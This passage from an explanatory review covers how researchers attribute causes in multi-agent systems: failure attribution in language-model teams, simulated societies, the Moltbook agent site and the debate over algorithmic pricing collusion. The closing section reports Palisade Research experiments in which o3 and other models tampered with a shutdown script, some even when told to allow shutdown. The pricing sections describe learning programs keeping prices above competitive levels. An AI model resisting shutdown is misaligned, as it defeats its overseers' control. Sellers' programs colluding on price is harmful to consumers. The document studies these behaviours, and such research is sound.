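| Something the substitutes share, such as the rules | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The cases in the top three rows have the same Shapley values but need different repairs. Replacing one robot ends the collisions if it takes both robots to cause them, halves them if each robot adds half, and changes nothing if either robot is enough. Engineers should therefore report all four results, not just the Shapley values. The results also depend on the substitute used, since a robot that stands in the doorway would cause collisions of its own. Larger groups have many more combinations. Ten agents have 1,024, each of which needs several replays, so engineers usually have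 to test a sample.

To test whether the rules caused an outcome, engineers keep the same agents and change how they interact. Cemri, Pan and colleagues did this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) with ChatDev, a team of language models that write software together. Changing who had the final say raised the team's success by 9.4%, which suggests that some failures came from the team's rules rather than from a weak member.

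*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two similar cases in teams that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. One way to test the first explanation is to have the same agents record their estimates before they see any criticism.

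### Partners from different training runs

Substitutes can also come from other training runs of the same system. Researchers call this cross-play, and Lanctot and colleagues introduced a way to measure its effect, joint policy correlation. They trained several pairs of agents under identical conditions except for the random seed. They then matched the first agent of every pair with the second agent of every pair and averaged each combination's total score over 100 episodes. If D is the average for agents that trained together and O is the average for agents that didn't, the proportional loss is

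(D − O) / D.

In a game of laser tag on a small map, agents that had trained together scored 30.44, while agents that hadn't scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map, where agents could see less of what was going on, the loss was 71.7%. In a game of collecting apples, the loss was only 0.3%, presumably because the agents didn't need to coordinate.

Lanctot and colleagues reduced the problem by training each agent against a mixture of policies instead of a single changing partner. The losses in laser tag fell to 5.5% on the small map and 15.0% on the largest. On the small map, these agents scored 28.20 with their own partners, slightly below the independent learners, but 26.63 with strangers, well above them.

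Separate training runs also produce different teams of language models. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) reports three training runs for each setting because teams that learn how to organise themselves can settle on different patterns of collaboration. Repeated runs show whether a team's performance is typical, but measuring how far each agent depends on its own team's habits would require swapping members between teams.

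A large loss in cross-play shows that the agents' behaviour depends on the partner, but it doesn't prove that they were following a fixed routine. Drivers who all keep left do well together, as do drivers who all keep right, but a mixed group will crash even if each driver is responding sensibly to what the others normally do. To find out whether an agent is responding to its partner, researchers have to change what the partner does and see whether the agent adjusts. Rematching is useful whenever they suspect that a partnership produced the outcome, for instance with pricing programs that keep prices high, or with the PAIRED adversary and its antagonist.

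### Naming the culprit in a team of language models

Teams of language models leave a written record, so one way to look for the cause of a failure is to read it. Cemri and colleagues sorted such records into 14 types of failure under three headings: the design of the system, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Which types can occur depends partly on how the team is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of them, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps a separate context.

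Knowing the type of failure doesn't identify which agent made the mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked language models to name the responsible agent and the decisive step in failures from a collection called Who&When. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a second collection that also records what each agent had been told and shown before it acted.

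| Study | Data | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 records from seven systems | A language model labelled most of them; agreement between people was 0.88, where 1 is perfect | Types of failure only |
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 failures from 127 systems | Three experts read the logs and discussed doubtful cases until they agreed | Agent 53.5%, step 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 failures from three systems | Experts labelled independently (agreement 0.72 on the agent, 0.64 on the step), then settled unclear cases together | Agent 66.7%, step 33.3% |

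Zhang and colleagues got their best figure for naming the agent when the model read the whole log at once, and their best figure for naming the step when it read the log one step at a time. Random guessing, averaged in the same way, would find the right agent about 21% of the time and the right step about 12%. The model was therefore much better than chance at naming the agent but hardly better at naming the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy at both fell almost to zero.

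In Chen and colleagues' tests, one method found the right step 30% of the time with the full record, but only 17% when the agents' inputs were left out. Their best method also reran the system from suspect steps to test possible causes, which raised the figure to 33.3%. The judge had the correct answer to each task in these tests. Without it, the best method found the right agent 60.6% of the time and the right step 27.6%. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

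Other researchers have trained specialised judges. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) presents a lightweight program that beat language models at finding the decisive step in Who&When and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a language model trained on about 2,500 failures with labelled steps. A judge trained this way learns to reproduce the labels, so its usefulness for diagnosis depends on how accurate they are.

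### Is a human label a true cause?

Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if replacing that step with a correct action would turn the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, they blame the earliest. Their experts judged this by reading the logs, without correcting the suspect steps and rerunning the system. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, nobody could reliably identify the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

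The definition is also too broad, because it assumes that every step after the corrected one is corrected too. Suppose an agent makes a harmless slip at step 1 and a fatal error at step 5. Correcting step 1 and everything after it produces a success, so under a literal reading of the definition, the harmless slip caused the failure.

The alternative is to correct one step and let the agents continue on their own. Their choices are partly random, so engineers need to compare the corrected runs with uncorrected ones restarted from the same point. If six of ten corrected runs succeed and four of ten uncorrected runs also succeed, the difference could easily be chance.

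Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 4, and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 6. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the agent that invented the fact is to blame. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. If the failure needed both mistakes, each agent's Shapley value is ½, and blaming only one leaves out half of the explanation. Switching definitions could change a judge's answers from all correct to all wrong.

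More recent work is moving away from attributing a failure to a single cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps in one run may pass the counterfactual test, although it still tries to identify a single step. *ASCon* (2026) allows the correct answer to include several agents, steps and types of failure.

Even a list of steps may leave out the cause. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Survey on AgentOps* that the problem may start in the instructions, before the first step. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) adds that accidents can arise from interactions between components even when each one works as designed.

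Human labels are therefore informed guesses about the cause, and high agreement shows only that experts guess alike. They are still useful for choosing which steps to correct and rerun first. They may also be good enough to identify which agent causes the most failures. In the one system where Zhang and colleagues checked this, all three of their methods correctly identified that agent, despite being wrong about many individual failures.

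### Do simulated societies show anything about real ones?

Some researchers use groups of language models to simulate human societies, in the tradition of Schelling's housing model. The agents have personalities, memories and conversations, and the researchers watch whether rumours, friendships or political camps form. A cause found in such a simulation is supposed to hold for people as well.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 such studies and found the evidence weak. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether people or another language model found the agents' behaviour believable. Most studies ran the simulation only once, and none did the sensitivity analysis Larooij and Törnberg considered necessary. Even the careful comparisons often tested the wrong thing. For example, researchers simulating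 how a recommendation algorithm divides people might check whether the simulated posts read like real ones, which reveals little about how people react to each other.

Larooij and Törnberg also doubt that language models suit this kind of research. Schelling's model is useful because it is simple enough for people to see why segregation happens. A society of language models is too complicated for that, and its agents may just repeat patterns from their training text.

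Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, accept much of this criticism but want to keep the method. They propose that the more ambitious a claim is, the more variations of the simulation it should survive. To show why, they had language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs for each condition. They gave every player the same description, that of a strategic agent that wants to maximise its payoff, and varied only its format, using plain prose, a bulleted list or a table.

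When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who used only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format made little difference. Changing how GPT-5.2 saw the history of the game had little effect. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the table produced the least cooperation. Tests against fixed strategies are easier to interpret, but they leave out the feedback between players that respond to each other, which may turn a small difference into a large one.

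Ye and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that every method is sensitive to something, and they reply that other fields have developed standard ways to check for this. Some critics would also use these simulations only to suggest hypotheses. Ye and colleagues respond that people already use them to evaluate policies, so those uses need the strictest checks. The third objection is cost, and they recommend first testing the settings most likely to undermine the claim being made.

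This is a sensible answer to the problem of artefacts, but it doesn't address Larooij and Törnberg's main objection. A result that holds across every change of format and model may still be true of language models but not of people. The only way to find out is to compare the simulation with human behaviour on the point it is meant to explain.

### How much of Moltbook was human?

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. People owned the agents and could tell them what to post, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a site with no human users "in the interaction loop". Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site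 claimed, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to separate autonomous posting from human influence. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classed as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

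Li then looked for the first appearance of six themes that had attracted wide attention. None came from a clearly autonomous account. The posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency started with irregular accounts. The phrase "my human" echoed the site's instructions, which included a suggestion that agents share something they had helped their human with.

The timing test is less reliable than these percentages suggest. An agent that posts ten times, exactly four hours apart except for one 48-hour gap, scores above 1.5 and counts as human-influenced even if nobody prompted it. An outage could cause such a gap, and Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the study. Li could not check the test against accounts known to be prompted or unprompted. The test also excluded the 82% of authors with fewer than five posts.

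Li's main check was the shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Li argues that human-influenced agents came back first because their owners were paying attention. But Li also explains a rise in autonomous accounts by saying that they didn't need their owners to log them in and came back before the owners did. These explanations can't both be right, so the shutdown is weak support for the test.

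Other studies found patterns that look social. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers about 185,000 active agents, reports that they show many of the statistical regularities found in human communities. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and objected when others broke a community's norms. But *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may only have looked like a social network, because agents had little sustained exchange with each other. None of these patterns rules out human prompting, since people who direct agents can also respond to upvotes.

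*Form Without Function* (2026) comes closer to a causal test by comparing behaviour before and after changes to the site's instructions. The amount of posting, commenting and spam changed with the instructions, while the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary did not. The study attributes the unchanged habits to the underlying models, but the software that most of the agents shared could also have caused them.

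Human prompting probably explains much of Moltbook's most famous content, but nobody has reliably measured how much. Li's 54.8% is the share of accounts with irregular timing, so it doesn't tell us how many posts people requested. A better test would be to run copies of the same agents on several closed sites, with no human prompts on some and recorded prompts on others. If new religions appeared regularly on the sites without prompts, that would show that agents don't need human prompts to start them.

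## Have pricing algorithms learned to collude or failed to learn to compete?

Two learning programs that set prices in a simulated market often end up charging far more than competition should allow, even though nobody instructs them to and they can't communicate. Researchers agree about the high prices but not about the cause. The programs may have learned to punish each other's price cuts, which would make the high prices a genuine strategy, or each may have stopped exploring before it learned that a lower price would earn more. The evidence so far is mixed. In the best-studied market, the programs do retaliate, and a brief price cut usually loses money, but a better-planned deviation would usually pay.

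### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Most of the argument is about one simulated market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every period both sellers choose a price at the same moment. A seller that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

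units and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing.

The competitive price is about 1.473. When both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in that period by changing its own price. The monopoly price, which gives the two sellers the highest joint profit, is about 1.925. The table shows what one seller earns in a period at each combination of these prices.

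| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.925 | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Seller charges 1.473 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

Both sellers earn more at the high price than at the low one. But either could raise its profit from 0.338 to 0.368 by undercutting the other, so high prices need an explanation.

Each program chooses from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remembers only the two prices from the previous period. That gives it 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 estimates to learn. The programs update these estimates by the same rule as the corridor robot, with profit as the reward.

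In the main experiment, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The chance of choosing a random price starts at 100% and falls to about 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Training ends when neither program has changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods.

Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain,

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

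which is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. Over 1,000 sessions it averaged 85%. With three sellers it was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

### The forced price cut

Economists usually call high prices collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments gives each firm a reason to keep its price up. To look for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues took two trained pricing programs and forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned policies.

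The rival responded by cutting its own price. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The seller forced to cut first lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

This looks like a brief price war followed by forgiveness, and other results seemed to support that reading. After one seller was forced to make a small price cut, both sellers then charged even less than the reduced price. Calvano and colleagues argued that a system drifting mechanically back to its resting point would be unlikely to move further away first. The high prices also depended on conditions that punishment needs to work. A seller that gives little weight to future profits has little to lose from retaliation, and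 when the discount factor γ fell to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. Rounding to the nearest permitted price could account for 12 of those 16 percentage points. Programs with no memory can't respond to a cut, and their profit gains were also small.

### High prices without punishment

Other researchers have produced high prices in markets where punishment is impossible. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) traces the result to how programs update their estimates of what each price earns. Suppose a seller charges 7 and its rival charges 8. A program that updates asynchronously, as the Q-learning sellers do, updates only its estimate for 7. One that updates synchronously also calculates what every other price would have earned against 8 and updates those estimates too.

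In their basic market, the two products are identical, each costs 2 to make, and customers will pay up to 10. The programs ignore future profits, so a threat of retaliation can't influence them. Synchronous sellers' prices quickly settled just above 2, while asynchronous sellers' prices stayed far higher. A seller can get stuck at a high price because its table keeps an old, low estimate of what undercutting would earn until the seller tries undercutting again. The corridor robot that never explored kept turning left for the same reason.

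When Asker and colleagues gave their programs memory and had them put some weight on future profits, even synchronous sellers charged more than the competitive price, though less than asynchronous ones. Punishment may therefore contribute to high prices. But a comparison with programs that couldn't react to past prices showed that much of the excess was not due to punishment.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes another route, called spontaneous coupling. The estimates of two independent learners tend to move together because each seller's profit depends on both prices. If two sellers without memory use the two prices in the table and tend to switch at the same time, each learns that the high price earns 0.338 and the low price 0.223. Both go back to the high price, and neither learns that undercutting alone would earn 0.368. Banchio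 and Mantegazza count this as a form of collusion, although it involves no threat.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2020) describe programs that bought and sold stored electricity and soon reached outcomes that looked collusive. They too suggest poor exploration as a cause.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, replied in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023) by separating two kinds of high price. They call collusion genuine if sellers keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation, and spurious if sellers are just missing a chance to earn more. They argue that spurious collusion comes mainly from exploring by optimistic initialisation, in which the programs start with estimates of what each price will earn that are far too high. When a program tries a price, it earns less than estimated, so the program lowers that estimate and moves on to another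 price. Exploration stops when the estimates have come down to realistic levels.

They compared optimistic initialisation with random exploration in a market where the product costs 1 and customers will pay up to 2. Under optimistic initialisation, prices stayed high even if the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profits. Under random exploration, sellers without memory almost always settled at 1.07, the lowest permitted price above cost. Sellers with memory also priced competitively when γ was low, but earned more than 80% of monopoly profits when it was high enough. Forced price cuts led to retaliation in the markets with random exploration, but not in those where the high prices were spurious.

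This is a good answer to the claim that the same failure to explore caused all these high prices. The original experiment used random exploration, and its high prices largely disappeared when punishment became impossible or pointless. But two other results make this evidence less conclusive.

*On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) simulated sellers without memory that explored at random, and still found high prices when the discount factor γ was high. Prices fell as γ fell, even though these sellers couldn't punish anyone. Xu and Zhao's explanation is that every update adds γ times the best current estimate, which inflates the estimates and interrupts undercutting. A fall in prices at low γ is therefore not clear evidence that punishment was keeping prices high. They also prove that if a little exploration continues for long enough, only the competitive outcome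 lasts in their class of games. The two teams disagree about how memoryless sellers behave under random exploration, perhaps because their training settings differ.

The other result concerns memory. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) let each program observe and remember only its own last price. These sellers could still sustain high prices, even against unfamiliar rivals. A seller that can't see its rival's price can't retaliate against a cut, so memory must be able to raise prices in some other way. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* describes one possibility, in which a seller punishes itself by following its own price cut with a spell of low prices, without observing what its rival did.

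### Two pairs that respond to a cut in the same way

The forced cut has a more basic weakness. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) exposed it by reducing the market to the two prices in the table. A strategy then consists of four instructions, one for each combination of last period's prices. This gives 256 possible pairs of strategies, few enough to check them all.

In one of these pairs, the balanced pair, both sellers charge the high price if their last prices matched and the low price if they didn't. In another, the lopsided pair, both sellers charge the low price only after seller A has undercut seller B.

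Suppose A is forced to cut its price for one period. In both pairs, A earns 0.368 in that period because B still charges the high price. Both then charge the low price for a period, and A earns 0.223. After that, both return to the high price, and A earns 0.338 again. A would have earned more by keeping its price high, provided γ is above about 0.27.

The balanced pair is an equilibrium at γ = 0.95, meaning that neither seller can gain by changing its strategy alone. The lopsided pair is not an equilibrium, because A doesn't react when B undercuts it. B could charge the low price in every period and earn 0.368 each time, 9% more than it earns now.

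| Test | Balanced pair | Lopsided pair |
|---|---|---|
| B's response when A cuts | Low price for one period | Low price for one period |
| Starting prices from which both return to the high price | All | All |
| Does a one-period cut by A pay? | No | No |
| Does a one-period cut by B pay? | No | Yes |
| Most that either seller could gain by changing strategy | 0% | 9% |

Forcing B to cut its price would expose this pair. But with 15 prices, a seller could follow a huge number of plans, and an exploitable pair might pass every test that involves a single cut. Finding the most profitable plan avoids this problem.

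Den Boer and colleagues also trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning programs on the two prices. In 41% of pairs, both sellers followed the balanced strategy. In another 2.4%, both followed a grim trigger, which responds to any price cut by charging low prices permanently. About 53% of pairs ended with strategies that weren't an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a substantial part of the high pricing came from pairs that weren't genuinely colluding. When exploration faded more slowly, the share of genuinely collusive pairs rose to about 55%. At least in this small market, the same learning rule can produce both genuine and spurious collusion.

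Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, report that price rises are followed by price wars too. Punishing a price rise is odd, because the rival has just made itself easier to undercut. They add that programs can settle on outcomes worse than competition and punish moves away from those as well. However, they accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues point out that even a grim trigger strategy punishes price rises. They still consider the collusion genuine, although they find it puzzling that programs would learn by trial and error to punish a rise.

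### Tests on 1,024 frozen pairs

The fullest set of tests so far is from November 2026. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the original 15-price market, then switched off learning and exploration. They used a collusion index based on prices instead of profits:

(average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

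It averaged 0.669, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775. If both sellers charge that price, their profit gain is about 87%, close to the 85% in the original study. The forced price cut also reproduced the original pattern. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.303 on average, and prices returned to their earlier level or cycle in 98.2% of pairs. The 2020 result therefore did not come from a bug in one team's code.

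Next, the researchers asked how much can be learned from the return to high prices. When both policies are frozen, each of the 225 possible price pairs determines the next one, so prices must eventually settle or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of policies (89.3%), all 225 starting points led to the same stable prices or the same cycle. With those policies, prices would return to that outcome after any disturbance.

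As a null model, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers. These untrained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70.4% of trials and took about 14 periods, while trained pairs returned in 99.2% and took about 5. A return alone is therefore weak evidence of a learned strategy.

The return of prices from every starting point isn't evidence against punishment either. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this their pivotal test, but the balanced pair also returns in every case, and it is a genuine equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues reported that prices returned from every state in 92% of their sessions and took this to mean that the programs forgive any deviation, an interpretation that fits the result as well as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's does.

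The rival's price cut is harder to explain as an accident. The 15 prices average about 1.70, so a seller that picked one at random would cut its price from 1.775 by only about 0.08 on average. The trained rivals cut theirs by almost four times as much. When the researchers forced a seller to raise its price, the rival also cut its own, to about 1.51, in 960 pairs.

Early training may explain part of this. As exploration fades, the two sellers visit only a few states around their usual prices, and their estimates for the others remain much as they were when both sellers priced at random. The best response to a rival that prices at random is about 1.58, according to den Boer and colleagues. Any shock, up or down, could therefore push a seller into a state where it still prices low, as it learned to do early in training. But trained rivals went lower than 1.58 after both kinds of shock, so early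 training can't fully explain their response.

Other tests matched the frozen programs with unfamiliar rivals. One rival started at a cooperative price and followed a grim trigger strategy. Of the 2,048 programs, 77% undercut it within four periods, which set off permanently low prices. This shows that few programs had a general rule for keeping a cooperative rival cooperative. It is weaker evidence about how they treat their own partners, because frozen policies are often unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

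Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also checked whether a table with one period of memory could hold a punishment rule by writing two such rules by hand. The first charged the competitive price for as long as the rival's price was low, then ended the punishment. The second, a grim trigger, kept punishing whenever its own previous price was low. Both worked as intended, so the size of the table doesn't prevent punishment.

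### New partners and finer prices

Rematching frozen sellers from different training runs lowered the collusion index from 0.669 to 0.134 over 2,000 new pairings. If both sellers charge the price corresponding to 0.134, the profit gain is about 22%. This is close to the result of Calvano and colleagues, who rematched their programs with learning left on and saw profit gains fall at first from 85% to about 20%. Their programs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the time they had originally needed. Eschenbaum and colleagues reached a similar result with frozen sellers and 20 prices, and attributed it to overfitting, meaning that each program had adapted too closely to its training partner.

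Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that a convention belongs to a pair of sellers and that neither seller takes it into a new pairing. That is a fair description, and the result resembles the laser-tag agents' losses when playing with strangers. But two members of different human cartels might also fail to cooperate at first, if each expected a different price or a different response to cheating. Rematching sellers whose old pairs had charged the same price still gave an index of only 0.138. This rules out a simple disagreement over price, but the sellers may still have learned incompatible ways of punishing cheating.

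The number of permitted prices also matters, more than we would expect if fear of retaliation keeps prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices while keeping the same price range and two million training steps. They trained another 1,024 pairs for each number of prices.

| Permitted prices | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.23 |

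This looks like an artefact of the coarse grid, but the finer grids also gave the programs far more estimates to learn in the same time (a million with 100 prices, instead of 3,375). Calvano and colleagues, who trained each session until behaviour settled, still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices, whereas an index of 0.24 corresponds to a gain of only about 37%. The size of the effect therefore probably depends on training time as well as the grid. To separate the two, researchers would need to give each estimate the same amount of exploration on every grid.

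### Does any deviation pay?

Both sides accept that prices are high and that a one-period cut usually loses money. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that such a cut was unprofitable in 946 of their pairs (92%). On average, it gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards. The two sides disagree about whether the seller could have gained from some other deviation. If it could, the retaliation doesn't make the high price the seller's best choice.

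A single price cut can fail even when a longer plan that starts with the same cut would succeed. In an invented example, two sellers each earn 10 per period. One cuts its price and earns 14, and the rival responds with a lower price. The first seller's learned policy then earns 6, 7, 8 and 9 while prices recover, so the cut gains 4 in the first period and loses 10 over the next four. But suppose a price just below the rival's new one would have earned 11 without causing the rival to change its price again. A seller that knew this could earn 14, then 11 in every later period, and never return to the original price.

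Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for such plans by holding one seller's strategy fixed and treating it as part of the other's environment. That environment has only 225 states, so a computer can find the best response exactly. Switching to it would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

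This seems to contradict the original study. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions, both programs gave a best response in the states they visited. The researchers put the average loss from imperfect choices in those states at 0.2% and saw very little scope for exploiting the programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only one changed price at a time, after which the program went back to its usual policy. A plan that departs from the usual prices and keeps choosing better ones can gain much more.

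In the original figures, the loss averaged 1.8% over all 225 states, including those the sellers seldom visit. With γ = 0.95, the discount weights on all periods add up to 20, so improving by that much in every period would gain about 36%. A best-response gain of 17.5% is therefore compatible with small losses from any single choice.

The two studies also trained their programs differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after a fixed number of steps and restarted the market from random prices every 10,000 steps. They then trained five more pairs by the original rules, without restarts, until behaviour settled. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best response still gained 10.4% on average. Five pairs are too few for a precise average, but the lower figure suggests that unfinished training caused part of the 17.5%. The most useful next step would be to train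 a larger sample by the original rules.

A best response is a demanding standard because the computer calculates it from the rival's whole policy and holds that policy fixed, whereas a real rival would go on learning. High prices might last for years if no firm found the more profitable plan. But Calvano and colleagues' own distinction depends on whether sellers are missing opportunities to earn more, and by that standard most of these pairs are at least partly spurious. Their retaliation makes a brief price cut costly but is too weak to make the high price the best choice.

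Researchers could test more directly whether retaliation keeps the price up. They could stop one seller from learning, rewrite its table so that it ignores price cuts, and let the other seller resume learning with some exploration. The learner should start to undercut. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with the retaliation left in place. If the learner undercuts just as readily, retaliation wasn't holding it back.

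### Sellers with neural networks

The strongest recent evidence for learned punishment comes from *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), which used a different kind of program, soft actor-critic agents. Each agent has one neural network to choose prices and another to estimate their value. It can choose any price in a range, and each observation also changes its estimates for similar prices. Frick trained 100 pairs of agents for 50,000 periods in the same market, far fewer periods than Q-learning needs.

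Frick reports that, in simulations, learned punishments made 36% of the tested one-period price cuts unprofitable, with each seller in a pair tested separately. In the sessions where the cut was unprofitable, the rival cut its price too, and the two sellers then raised their prices again by matching each other's small increases. Of these unprofitable cuts, 83% were still unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five periods.

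One run that Frick examined closely is hard to reconcile with a mechanical return. Prices could settle at two levels, one near the competitive price and one much higher. After a small deviation, they returned to the higher level, but after a larger one they fell to the lower level. These sellers responded differently to different deviations, unlike most of the Q-learning pairs.

The 36% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of cuts were already unprofitable. A seller near the competitive price has almost nothing to gain from a cut, so it can pass the test without having learned to punish. The gains and losses were also tiny. Averaged over 100 periods, the median cut gained 0.003% at the end of training, and only a quarter of cuts lost more than 0.0017%. On this measure, the loss of 3–4% of discounted profit in the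 original study would be at least 0.5%.

The average profit gain was also modest, at about 30%, less than the 40% that Frick gives for sellers who choose prices at random. Another learning algorithm, PPO, passed 80% in about 5,000 periods, but by charging high prices whatever its rival did. High prices are therefore a poor guide to whether programs have learned to punish, even in the same market.

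Frick didn't compute full best responses, so these results don't contradict the tests on Q-learning pairs. Computing best responses exactly is difficult when prices are continuous, but researchers could train a new seller against a frozen one, much as others trained a program to beat KataGo at Go. If the new seller earned more than the one it replaced, the original pair was not in equilibrium. If it didn't, the pair might be in equilibrium, or the new seller might have learned badly.

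### From simulated sellers to real markets

Even genuine collusion may come too late to be worth much to a firm. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1% to its discounted profit. The Q-learning programs take hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and during the first 165 they choose nearly every price at random. Random pricing still earns 0.280 per period on average, more than the competitive 0.223, but only because most of the 15 permitted prices are above the competitive one. If the permitted prices are spread evenly around the competitive price, random pricing earns 0.172.

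Firms could train their programs in simulations before using them, as Calvano and colleagues suggest. But the rematching results imply that much of what a program learns with one partner is of little immediate use with another. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both firms would have to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time. It argues that so much coordination suggests an explicit agreement, which competition law already covers. Speed remains a problem even with Frick's faster-learning agents, since 50,000 hourly price changes would take nearly six years.

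Pricing algorithms do have some effect in real markets. Frick describes a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, in which profit margins rose by almost a third when two nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms. When only one did, margins didn't change significantly. This suggests that interaction between the algorithms matters, but Calvano and colleagues note that such studies typically can't identify the mechanism.

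The mechanism affects which remedy would work. If sellers fail to learn what lower prices would earn, giving them that information should bring prices down, as it did in the basic market of Asker and colleagues. If retaliation keeps prices high, regulators might want to discourage retaliation. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) presents a method that does this by lowering a program's reward when its choices depend on whether its rival has just deviated. The method greatly reduced collusion in simulated markets.

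That success doesn't settle the dispute, because Sivachandran and Paleja assume that retaliation sustains the high prices. Their method has a second component, which steers the programs towards the competitive outcome and might lower prices by itself. Testing each component alone would show how much of the reduction comes from discouraging retaliation.

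## When a language-model agent misbehaves, is the cause the instructions, the setup or the model?

Investigators can't search a language model exhaustively for a better plan, as they can a pricing program's table, but they can reword its instructions, change its environment and read the reasoning it writes between actions. They have used all three methods to find out why some models interfere with a command that would shut them down.

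### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a few easy maths problems on a simulated computer. The model fetched each problem by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that fetching the next problem would shut the computer down. The model could fetch it anyway and leave the task unfinished, or tamper with the shutdown script and carry on. In the first experiments, in 2025, OpenAI's model o3 tampered with the script in 79 runs out of 100.

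The instructions in those runs didn't tell o3 to permit a shutdown. When Palisade's researchers added "allow yourself to be shut down", Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied every time, but three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs.

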